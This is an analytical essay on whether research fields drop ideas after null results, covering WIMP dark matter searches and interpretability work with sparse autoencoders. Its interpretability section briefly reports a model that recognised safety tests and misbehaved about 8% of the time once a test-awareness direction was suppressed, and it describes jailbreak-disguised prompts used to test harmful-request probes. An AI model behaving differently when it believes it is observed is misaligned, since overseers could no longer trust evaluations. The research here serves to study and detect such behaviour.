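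A leading scientist's status can also keep others out of a field. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely, and compared these fields with similar ones whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Myers mentions less competition and fewer gatekeepers as possible reasons why scientists from neighbouring fields moved in. Some good work apparently had to wait until a star died, but this does not show that the stars deliberately blocked anyone, since outsiders may have been reluctant to compete with them.

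Early luck with grants can also affect a researcher's funding for years. In a 2018 study of Dutch grants for recent PhDs, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared applicants whose review scores were just above the cut-off with those just below it, two groups of nearly equal merit. Over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners' achievements with the first grant explained this difference. Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied less often afterwards.

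That study followed people rather than ideas, but if scientists rarely change topic, as Myers found, an advantage for certain people will also help whatever they were working on. An idea could therefore keep its funding for years after the reasons for it had weakened, even if every reviewer was honest.

### Two long searches

Physicists spent about half a century looking for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them in 1969 with large aluminium bars, but others could not reproduce the result. LIGO, a pair of American observatories that use lasers to measure minute changes in distance, ran from 2002 to 2010 without a detection. Its team then installed far more sensitive instruments, which detected waves from two merging black holes in September 2015.

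The physicists had two good reasons to continue. First, they already had strong indirect evidence for gravitational waves, because two neutron stars discovered in 1974 were spiralling together at the rate Einstein's theory predicts. Second, they had estimated in advance how often their detectors should find something. In 2010 the LIGO team and its European partners published a best guess that the original detectors would detect 0.02 neutron star collisions a year and the new ones 40. The estimate was very uncertain, but it led physicists to expect the early null results, which therefore gave them little reason to lower their credence. Several years without a detection from the new detectors would have been a serious problem.

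By contrast, the search for proton decay quickly ruled out the simplest grand unified theory. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed this theory in 1974, treating the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of a single force. It implies that protons eventually decay, and by the early 1980s theorists had calculated an average lifetime of no more than about 10³¹ years. This could be tested with 3,300 tonnes of water, which contain about 10³³ protons, because roughly a hundred of them should then decay each year. A detector of about that size in an Ohio salt mine found none of the expected decays, and in 1983 its team reported that the lifetime for the main type of decay had to be above about 6 × 10³¹ years.

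More complicated unified theories allow protons to live longer, so physicists kept looking. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the lower limit on the proton's lifetime to more than 10³⁴ years. No one has seen a proton decay, but the water detectors were still a good investment because they had other uses. In 1987 two of them detected neutrinos from an exploding star, and in 1998 Super-Kamiokande provided strong evidence that neutrinos have mass.

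The search for WIMPs is more like the search for proton decay than the search for gravitational waves. The indirect evidence was for dark matter, not for WIMPs in particular, and physicists had no agreed prediction of how often a WIMP should hit a detector. Citing LIGO as a reason to be patient with WIMPs, or with a struggling AI safety agenda, would require some equivalent of the two neutron stars and the published detection rates. LIGO is also an example picked from the searches that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often patience is rewarded.

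### Five tests

The models and cases suggest five things to check in both WIMP research and AI safety, none of which is decisive alone. The documents usually show whether anyone made a prediction or named a stopping point, but movements of money and people are harder to interpret.

1. Did researchers fix their predictions beforehand? They should have published a number, or a standard that a method had to meet, before the result came in. The simplest unified theory failed quickly because its predicted lifetime was already in print.
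2. Did resources move after the results? A reasonable field should shift some of its people and money away from an idea that has become less likely, but not all of them, and the shift may take years. If an idea's share of the field stays the same or grows through a series of clear failures, that suggests favouritism, unless its rivals have done even worse.
3. Did funders support rivals? Staying with a disappointing idea does little harm if others are working on the alternatives, and a great deal if nobody is. Rivals that need a critical mass of people may need support before they have results to show.
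4. Did people without a stake judge the work? Those who know an idea best have often built their careers on it. Experts from neighbouring fields, or researchers who would gain nothing from either outcome, are better placed to say whether the next step is worth its cost.
5. Did anyone name a stopping point? Bertone's 2010 deadline for WIMPs is an example. A stopping point can be a date, a level of sensitivity or a failed comparison with a simpler method, and it counts for more if the people who named it went on to reduce their own work when they reached it.

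## Did money and attention follow the WIMP results?

Attention moved away from WIMPs, but money mostly did not. Theorists began turning to other candidates around 2010, while funders kept paying for larger WIMP detectors. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy (DOE) postponed its share of the next detector until the early 2030s, but it attributed the delay to its budget, not the null results.

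### What physicists wrote about

Allzén tracked which candidates appeared in the records of 177,284 papers containing the phrase "dark matter" from the Astrophysics Data System, a database of astronomy and physics papers. Papers mentioning WIMPs peaked around 2010. After that, interest split between much lighter candidates, such as axions, and much heavier ones, such as primordial black holes, which would have formed soon after the Big Bang.

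The peak came before the strictest limits. In 2012 and 2013, XENON100 and LUX ruled out the cross-sections that Peskin had predicted, so those results probably sustained the decline but did not start it. A run of false alarms may be part of the explanation. *Direct detection of dark matter* (Misiaszek and Rossi, 2023) follows the subject through successive editions of the field's standard reference work. By 2013 its main chart showed possible signals from four experiments, including DAMA and CDMS, all in roughly the same region. By 2018 all four had gone. Hopes were high in those years. In 2009 the cosmologist Carlos Frenk, whom Allzén quotes, was willing to bet that scientists would identify dark matter within five years. Researchers presumably wrote some of the papers around the peak in response to the possible signals, and moved on when the signals faded.

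The count shows what physicists wrote about but not what they believed, because a paper that rules out a WIMP mentions WIMPs just as often as one that predicts them. Labels also change. Misiaszek and Rossi complain that physicists have renamed old candidates, for instance as "WIMP-like", after the original theory stopped working.

Experimenters seem to have changed direction much less than theorists. Juan Collar, a dark matter experimenter at the University of Chicago, wrote in Nautilus in 2017 that theorists were vigorously exploring alternatives while his fellow experimenters had "yet to change their ways". Most still followed the paper in which Mark Goodman and Edward Witten had proposed looking for nuclear recoils. That paper had close to 900 citations and was gaining them faster every year. By then Witten had endorsed a different candidate, a particle so light that its wavelength would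 span a galaxy.

Headcounts show the same trend, at least in Britain. *Impact Assessment*, by Araújo, Palladino and colleagues, reports that the number of British academics working on dark matter has at least doubled in the last decade. This figure covers all dark matter research, but the country's flagship experiment in that time has been LZ, a WIMP search.

### What funders paid for

American funders chose their current detectors in 2014 from a list they had drawn up earlier. According to Cottam (2014), the DOE invited proposals in March 2012 to develop a second generation of detectors. It funded five projects, and only those five could later receive DOE money for construction. Four were WIMP searches, and the fifth, ADMX-Gen2, was an axion search.

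In July 2014 the DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose three of the five. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Next Generation of Direct Detection Dark Matter Experiments Announced*, LZ and SuperCDMS would together cover heavy and light WIMPs, and ADMX-Gen2 would look for axions. CERN Courier's *A bright future for dark-matter searches* (2014) explains that the agencies were partly responding to P5, a panel that sets priorities for American particle physics about once a decade and had called for a broad dark matter programme. The announcement gave no funding amounts. In September, Physics Today's *Dark-matter searches* (2014) reported that the agencies were still finalising them and that LZ would be about 300 times as sensitive as LUX.

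The agencies committed to two more WIMP searches after a clear disappointment, since Peskin's forecast had already failed by then. But the call for proposals went out before LUX had published anything, and the agencies also funded the only axion project on the list. LZ began taking data around the end of 2021 and should run until 2027 or 2028, so the 2014 choice will have occupied a large team for about 14 years.

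The DOE later created a programme for small projects, the Dark Matter New Initiatives, mostly aimed at particles lighter than ordinary WIMPs. Winslow (2026), in *Status DMNI Experiments*, describes an enthusiastic response and "many excellent proposals". The DOE paid for five design studies and the construction of one experiment. Their progress since then has been uneven:

- CCM, a 10-ton argon detector at Los Alamos, finished a four-year run in 2025 with 60% of the particle beam it had planned for.
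- TESSERACT, which uses very cold crystals and liquid helium to look for particles lighter than 1 GeV, won approval to buy its major equipment in July 2025 and should start operating in 2029.
- OSCURA, a 10 kg detector made of silicon chips like those in cameras, is ready to build, but the DOE did not select it.
- LDMX, which would try to make light dark matter with an electron beam, has halved its projected cost to about $10 million by planning a smaller first version.
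- DMRadio, an axion search, is still in development and aims to have a full plan ready in 2029.
- The extension of ADMX to higher frequencies has yet to replace the existing experiment, which is still running.

In 2023, the P5 panel supported both large WIMP detectors and smaller experiments that survey "the wider set of dark matter theories", according to US Particle Physics' *The Recommended Particle Physics Program*. The panel also recommended a third-generation detector able to reach the neutrino fog, but the DOE deferred the detector two years later.

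The DOE's *Office of Science and HEP Overview* (Rameika, March 2026) lists four direct searches for dark matter up to 2035: LZ, SuperCDMS, ADMX-Gen2 and TESSERACT. Only TESSERACT is new, and it isn't looking for ordinary WIMPs. The list describes SuperCDMS as a search for low-mass dark matter, but in 2014 the agencies had presented it as a WIMP search. The total for WIMP spending would therefore depend on which description was used.

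The available figures are too patchy for such a total anyway, but they do show the difference in scale.

| Item | Looks for | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A next-generation xenon or argon detector | WIMPs and other rare events | Roughly $500 million to $1 billion | Brunner (2026) |
| British preparations for XLZD | The same | £8 million | Labmate Online's *Work begins on International project to detect dark matter* (2024) |
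| New caverns at LZ's laboratory | Neutrinos and dark matter | $13 million from South Dakota, plus a proposed $200 million, partly private | Heise (2026), in *SURF Overview* |
| LDMX, first version | Light dark matter | About $10 million | Winslow |
| All DOE particle physics, 2026 | | $1,235 million, including $412 million for projects | DOE Office of Science (2026) |

The next WIMP detector would cost as much as 50 to 100 experiments like LDMX, or 1 to 2.5 years of the DOE's spending on all particle physics projects. Several countries would share the cost.

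### The next detector

XLZD would hold 60 to 100 tonnes of xenon, compared with LZ's ten. The LZ and XENONnT teams and a European group called DARWIN agreed to work together in 2021 and formed a single collaboration in 2024. *Xe and Ar Dark Matter Experiment Status and Future* (Gaitskell, 2026) reports that the collaboration is evaluating four sites, in Britain, Italy, Canada and the United States, and expects to finish a conceptual design in early 2027.

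Gaitskell attributes the American deferral to "funding constraints". A year earlier, the DOE had indefinitely paused nEXO, a xenon experiment in neutrino physics, for the same reason. Both decisions came from a general shortage of money, so the deferral is weak evidence of how the DOE now rates WIMPs.

It has made Britain's decision much more important. Araújo and colleagues think that XLZD "would probably collapse" without major British participation, and that a British team of more than 80 physicists and engineers could then disband. They were arguing against a possible cut to their own field, so they had reason to stress the damage. Their case for hosting the detector at the Boulby mine in northern England rests heavily on technical skills, advanced manufacturing and investment in a neglected region. These may be good reasons to spend public money, but they don't depend on whether WIMPs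 exist. Araújo (2025) also lists "investment in XLZD by host nation" as a factor in choosing a site, so local politics could affect both where the detector goes and whether anyone builds it.

Other large detectors are going ahead. DarkSide-20k, which uses argon, is under construction at Gran Sasso. Italy is providing about half the money and the NSF about a quarter. Its builders plan to fill the detector in 2028 and run it for a decade, according to *Dark Matter Searches* (2026). The PandaX team in China is planning a larger xenon detector.

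### Why keep building?

Liquid xenon appeals to funders partly because a bigger tank should be more sensitive, so researchers can promise a definite improvement even if they can't promise a discovery. Few alternatives can offer that. Misiaszek and Rossi warn, however, that a working small detector does not prove that a big one will work, and they question why DarkSide-20k skipped the one-tonne stage. Problems did arise in XENONnT, where the electric field was too weak, which significantly limited the detector's sensitivity. In 2025 the team had to warm up the detector and open it to repair the grids.

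Existing teams and equipment also make it easier to continue. Gaitskell proposes running LZ for about three more years from 2028. After that, if the technique works, the team would dissolve a light element in the xenon and search for particles of 0.01 to 1 GeV. One stated benefit is that this "maintains US expertise" in xenon detectors. A working detector makes three more years of data relatively cheap, though the money already spent on it is no reason to continue. This cost argument is much stronger for extending LZ than for building XLZD.

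Collar's less flattering explanation is that heavy investment in the next WIMP detectors had produced "a sort of inertia", and that large collaborations were wasting their most inventive people. He thought a young physicist who loyally did a well-defined job might eventually be rewarded, while anyone with a new idea would find the available money already committed to WIMPs. He conceded that good experiments take a long time and that experimenters are expected to finish what they start. His evidence was mostly his own experience, and he prefers small experiments. OSCURA fits his account, since it was ready to build and got no construction money. But the DOE has also deferred the big WIMP detector, so a general lack of money explains OSCURA's case at least as well.

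The best argument in principle for favouring WIMPs came from supporters of rival candidates. In *Snowmass-2013 Cosmic Frontier 3 (CF3) Working Group Summary*, an American planning report on non-WIMP candidates, Kusenko and Rosenberg (2013) thought that if two particles are equally plausible but only one is easy to detect, it is right to spend more on that one, just as it makes sense to look for lost keys under a lamp post if they are no more likely to be anywhere else. Rosenberg helped lead the ADMX axion search, so he had no interest in promoting WIMPs.

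Their argument assumes that the candidates are equally plausible, and null results have made WIMPs less plausible. It also depends on the cost of the next step, and an experiment that needs up to a billion dollars to search further is less clearly a case of looking where it is easiest. Kusenko and Rosenberg themselves thought that a broad approach was "much more likely to succeed than a narrow pursuit" of one or a few candidates.

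XLZD could also do other physics. About 9% of natural xenon is xenon-136, so 80 tonnes would contain about seven tonnes of it. Physicists want to know whether this isotope ever decays by emitting two electrons and no neutrinos, which would show that neutrinos are their own antiparticles. Gaitskell says XLZD might approach the sensitivity planned for nEXO, which makes it more valuable now that nEXO is on hold. XLZD could also measure neutrinos from the Sun.

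Misiaszek and Rossi accept that such uses can help justify a large detector, but they object to treating them as the main purpose, because by-products could then justify a search for any untestable theory. A practical check would be to ask how much of XLZD's cost neutrino physicists would pay from their own budget.

### Is the next step worth its price?

Misiaszek and Rossi write that the whole community "is moving by inertia" after the push from a strong theory that has since faded, and they compare belief in WIMPs to the emperor's new clothes. Yet they conclude that the current searches are "absolutely valid" because the cost is still reasonable for the possible benefit, though they are less sure about the next generation. Rossi works at Gran Sasso, which houses XENONnT and is a candidate site for XLZD, so this doubt goes against his laboratory's interests.

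They also estimate the probability that dark matter consists of WIMP-like particles that detectors on Earth could find. They multiply five fractions:

- 5/89 for the mass, because WIMPs cover five of the 89 powers of ten in which dark matter particles or objects might lie.
- 4/20 for the cross-section, because detectors can reach about four of the 20 remaining powers of ten.
- 1/2 for the chance that the missing mass is really made of particles.
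- 1/10 for the chance that DAMA is right and about ten comparable experiments are wrong.
- 1/2 for the chance that dark matter feels any force besides gravity.

The product is about 1 in 3,560. They offer it half as a joke, but it shows what the disagreement is about. The DAMA factor does not belong in the product, since WIMPs could exist even if DAMA's signal has another cause. Removing it leaves 1 in 356. The mass factor, 5/89, is based on every power of ten being equally likely, so it gives no weight to the freeze-out argument. A physicist who found that argument completely convincing would replace 5/89 with 1 and get 1 in 20.

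In the earlier illustrations, XLZD had a 4% or 12% chance of success. At a 5% chance, a $500 million to $1 billion detector would cost $10 billion to $20 billion per expected discovery, about the price of the proposed Future Circular Collider. At a 1 in 356 chance, it would cost about $180 billion to $360 billion. So XLZD's value as a WIMP search depends mainly on how much physicists still trust a 1980s argument about the first nanosecond of the universe.

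### The migration that Collar predicted

In 2016, after LUX's final null result, Collar told Gizmodo that if XENON1T also found nothing, he expected "a mass migration to look for other dark matter candidates beyond the WIMP". XENON1T reported its first null results the following year.

There was no mass migration away from WIMPs, at least among experimenters. In *Dark Matter Hunt Fails to Find the Elusive Particles* (Scientific American, November 2017), Hooper described the mood as "a change in emphasis" and "not a wholesale retreat". David Spergel, an early proponent of WIMPs, said that physicists also needed to think about other kinds of dark matter and new experiments. The small-projects programme shows that many of them did. But the XENON1T team went on to build XENONnT and is now planning XLZD with the LZ team. Theorists had started moving before Collar made his forecast, so their move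 is not much evidence for it either.

Gaitskell, then co-spokesperson for LUX, gave Gizmodo the opposing view. He said physicists had explored only a fraction of the possible interaction rates and that this was "the kind of science that takes a lifetime". He added, "Ask me in 15 years where we stand." By 2031, when those 15 years end, LZ will probably have finished its main search, but on the DOE's current timetable the United States may not have started on LZ's successor.

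Collar also told students that if the next detectors found nothing, large WIMP searches would follow proton decay experiments "into oblivion" and physicists would spread their efforts more widely. Proton decay is a less gloomy precedent than he suggested, because Super-Kamiokande still looks for it while studying neutrinos. If XLZD goes ahead, WIMP searches could survive in a similar way.

### The rush to explain the LZ event

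Seven weeks after LZ announced an event on 1 September 2026, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cited 109 papers that had appeared since, about two a day. That gives a rough measure of how many physicists would return to the subject if they had a reason.

Not all of them were about WIMPs. *A Narrow Neutrino Window for the LZ Event* (Brdar and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites 15 dark matter explanations, mostly inelastic ones, but proposes that neutrinos were responsible. In their model, atmospheric neutrinos turn into a new particle with the help of surrounding dark matter, and this particle becomes a heavier one when it hits xenon. The incoming particle's energy must fall within a range less than 2 MeV wide, or it would also have struck oxygen nuclei in much larger neutrino detectors, which have detected no such collisions.

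Physicists have responded to weak hints like this before. XENON1T's 2020 report of an excess had about 600 citations by late 2023, according to Misiaszek and Rossi, even though the team had warned from the start that traces of tritium might explain it.

The best-known rush began in December 2015, when the ATLAS and CMS teams at the LHC reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. Theorists wrote roughly 500 papers about it before the excess disappeared in new data in August 2016. That is also about two a day, but many appeared in the first few weeks, so the initial rush was bigger than LZ's.

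Hardly anyone had expected a new particle at 750 GeV, and nobody had spent decades building detectors for it, yet theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. They evidently don't need a long attachment to an idea to do this, since a paper takes a few weeks and the first plausible explanations get the most citations. The response to LZ's event therefore shows that many theorists can turn to dark matter quickly, but it is weak evidence that they had been committed to WIMPs all along.

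### Attention passes, money does less well

By the five tests, attention shifted much as it should in a reasonable field. Peskin and Bertone had published predictions that could fail, and theorists moved towards rival candidates without abandoning WIMPs altogether. They did not need a committee's approval to do this, so it mattered less whether outsiders had judged the work. The main reason for doubt is that the decline in attention to WIMPs began before the strictest limits were published, so some of it may have been a change of fashion that happened to go in the right direction.

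Money followed the WIMP results less closely than attention did. Funders chose projects with definite sensitivity targets, but they do not seem to have said which results would make them stop. They gave rival ideas some support, but not much. One of the three projects chosen in 2014 was an axion search, and only two of the six small projects have reached the stage of buying or building a detector. To the funders' credit, the P5 panels included particle physicists with no stake in dark matter, but most of the people making the case for XLZD are those who would build it.

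WIMP researchers do have a stopping point. Gaitskell describes XLZD as a "definitive" search because, after about 1,000 tonne-years, uncertainty about the neutrino background would prevent much further progress. Misiaszek and Rossi report a common feeling that reaching this level is a "moral duty" before giving up on WIMPs, though they add that some physicists are already designing detectors to go beyond it. But the neutrino background sets this limit, which would be the same whether WIMPs had a 50% or a 0.1% chance of existing. Funders can therefore use it to judge when the method will stop making much progress, but not whether the remaining searches are worth paying for.

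Continuing the search still looks like a reasonable use of the money spent so far. LZ was a large improvement when much of the plausible range was untested, and running it for a few more years is a cheap way to check its odd event. XLZD is harder to justify as a WIMP search alone. The case for it would be stronger if neutrino physicists shared the cost and if funders first paid for small experiments such as LDMX, which would cost 1 or 2% as much as XLZD.

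## What happened to interpretability after sparse autoencoders disappointed?

Some leading interpretability researchers changed direction quickly. Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, in the same post that reported its disappointing results. Anthropic still uses SAEs but has since built a different tool that outperformed them in one of Anthropic's own tests. Many other researchers are still trying to improve SAEs, so far with modest success.

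### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and computes its next word from them. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. This works because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

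For example, two numbers can store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right concepts at half strength. If all three are present, the directions add up to zero and no concept is detected.

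An SAE follows similar steps, but it has to learn the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W and b values to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

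‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers, and allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time.

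Researchers hope that the features that rebuild activations most efficiently will also be the concepts the model uses, but the autoencoder's training loss doesn't directly reward this.

### Why SAEs became the favourite

The early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used an automated test of interpretability. A language model read passages that activated a feature, described the feature, and then used the description to predict how it would respond to other passages. SAE features consistently scored higher than features from other methods. The same year, researchers at Anthropic found features for DNA sequences and legal language in a small model. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs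 for its open Gemma models.

SAEs also need no labelled examples, so they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, later called the initial hopes "very ambitious". Researchers wanted to find such unknowns, represent them crisply and ideally break a model's activations down completely into concepts. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who reposted that discussion on an online forum, added that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and accurate account of what a model computes.

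Progress was also easy to measure. Researchers counted an SAE as better if it rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features, and they proposed one new design after another on this basis. DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, later decided that it had learned little from this measure about whether SAEs were useful.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They therefore tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model.

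The rival method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation, w·x + b, and classifies a prompt as harmful if the sum is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses the strengths of a few SAE features instead of the raw activation. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

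The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones came with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. A further 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used other disguises, such as an innocent request to repeat the harmful text in capitals.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

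Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

This test could not have shown that SAEs were better, because the linear probe already scored 0.999. It could show only whether SAEs matched that score, and they did not. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from a flaw in the data that the team had found using SAE features. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, and the team fixed this before training either probe.

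### A comparison on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs a better chance to outperform other methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page, and made many of them harder. In some tests they cut the training data to as few as two examples. In others they made one answer much rarer than the other or mislabelled up to half of the training examples.

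They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on validation data and uses whichever does best. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test score improved. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average score, which can happen when a probe scores best on the validation data by luck. In the harder conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain. Because noisy labels would make validation data unreliable, Kantamneni and colleagues tested that condition by comparing one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the SAE probe did no better. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, such as text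 in another language, SAE probes often did worse.

Two of the five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had also worked on DeepMind's test, and both studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope. The studies are therefore not independent, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with other SAEs.

### SAEs on random networks

Researchers also tested whether high interpretability scores show that SAE features reflect what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing, so an SAE should not find learned concepts in it. In many cases the features still scored close to those from trained models, especially for larger models.

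This is probably because text is full of simple patterns, and a random network preserves many of them. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe, so it scores highly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly stayed this simple throughout the network, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. SAEs were therefore capturing something the model had learned, but the usual score did not reflect it.

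Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They fixed its encoder or decoder at random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from them. These handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones:

| Measure | Normal SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
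| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still turn by up to 37°, which is enough to raise its similarity with a concept from 0 to 0.6. An SAE trained under this constraint can therefore learn a good deal.

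In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and checked how many SAEs could recover. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a sign of deception might be rare.

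### What does a strong baseline prove?

Marks accepted results like these but disputed what they meant. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with every feature a real concept and nothing missing, might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. On this view, DeepMind had tested a different idea, that classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and there had been little reason to believe that idea.

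A commenter on the forum also argued that a linear probe is trained to detect harmful intent as the people who labelled the data define it. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that found the model's version would then score worse than the probe despite describing the model correctly. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

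Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a score close to the linear probe's, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

They also disagreed about whether SAEs' poor results count against interpretability as a whole. Marks thought that when a simple method matches an interpretability tool, people should be less impressed with the tool and less confident that interpretability is needed at all. He counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier unless someone studies the direction it finds. By that definition, SAEs lost to a method that involves no understanding of the model, which weakens the case for the whole field. Someone who counts linear probes as interpretability would conclude only that one interpretability method had beaten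 another.

Marks's definition is better for deciding whether to fund research into how models work, because a probe can detect harmful intent without anyone learning how the model represents it. But the probe's success also shows that a model's internal activity contains usable safety information, which is a reason to keep studying that activity.

Marks said that a fairer test would let people use their understanding to choose which features a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three tasks with unfamiliar data. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the less relevant ones. In the task of spotting the phrase "living room", one of the eight seemed to concern scientific equipment. Dropping features raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, but the third needed all eight.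 These gains are small and come from only two tasks, but they suggest that Marks's idea deserves a larger trial.

How much the failures should lower confidence in SAEs depends on what people expected. Besides their own result, Smith and colleagues cited the 113-task comparison and other researchers' failures to beat simpler methods at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that SAEs are broadly useful, and expects a broadly useful tool to fail half of such tests and a tool of little use to fail nine in ten. One failure lowers their credence to 0.36, and four independent failures lower it to 0.09. If the four tests overlap enough to count as only two, it falls to 0.24. Marks had never expected SAEs to do better in such comparisons, so he had less reason to change his mind.

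### DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. They still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to this research if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They planned to study deliberately misaligned models, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between versions of a model.

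In December 2025 the team went further and stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. It adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it and try the simplest methods first, which may mean just reading what the model writes. An exploratory project gets a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, to show promise. The team advised extending it no more than once without a successful test.

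The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had apparently stopped misbehaving in the company's existing safety tests but had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did not improve on this simple technique.

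Critics objected that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will be useful are unlikely to make fundamental discoveries. One of them noted that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nobody ever fully understands a network.

DeepMind's team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did because they enjoy it. This claim, much like Kitcher's, is about where the next researcher should go. It depends on how many people are working on each approach, and neither side had those numbers.

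### Did later results reverse the verdict?

No one appears to have published a count of SAE papers by year or author. The closest substitute is a survey. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies, but these are a selection and come from several years. More than two dozen of the works it cites are dated 2026, though some had circulated earlier. SAE research clearly continued after DeepMind's announcement, but it is impossible to say whether it grew or shrank as a share of interpretability research.

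Much of the recent work cited here comes from universities, including Luxembourg, Bristol and University College London. Companies have also kept using SAEs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in October 2025 that it had worked with the Japanese firm Rakuten to deploy SAE probes in production to detect personal data.

The later results mostly support the 2025 verdict. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which a Llama model was steered to answer in a chosen language. A simple method using raw activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods were applied to different layers of the model, so SAEs may not account for the whole gap. The survey also suggests that some earlier studies favoured SAEs for classification because the probes used for comparison had only the activation at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes use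 the whole text, the SAEs' advantage shrank.

Newer designs have helped a little. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents one that clearly beats older SAEs on a standard set of benchmarks but improves on them "only marginally" on the 113 tasks. The second result is the better guide, because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six benchmarks and found the 113-task one the most reliable. Two of the others sometimes gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. If benchmarks are that unreliable, some of the improvements researchers have reported may have been noise.

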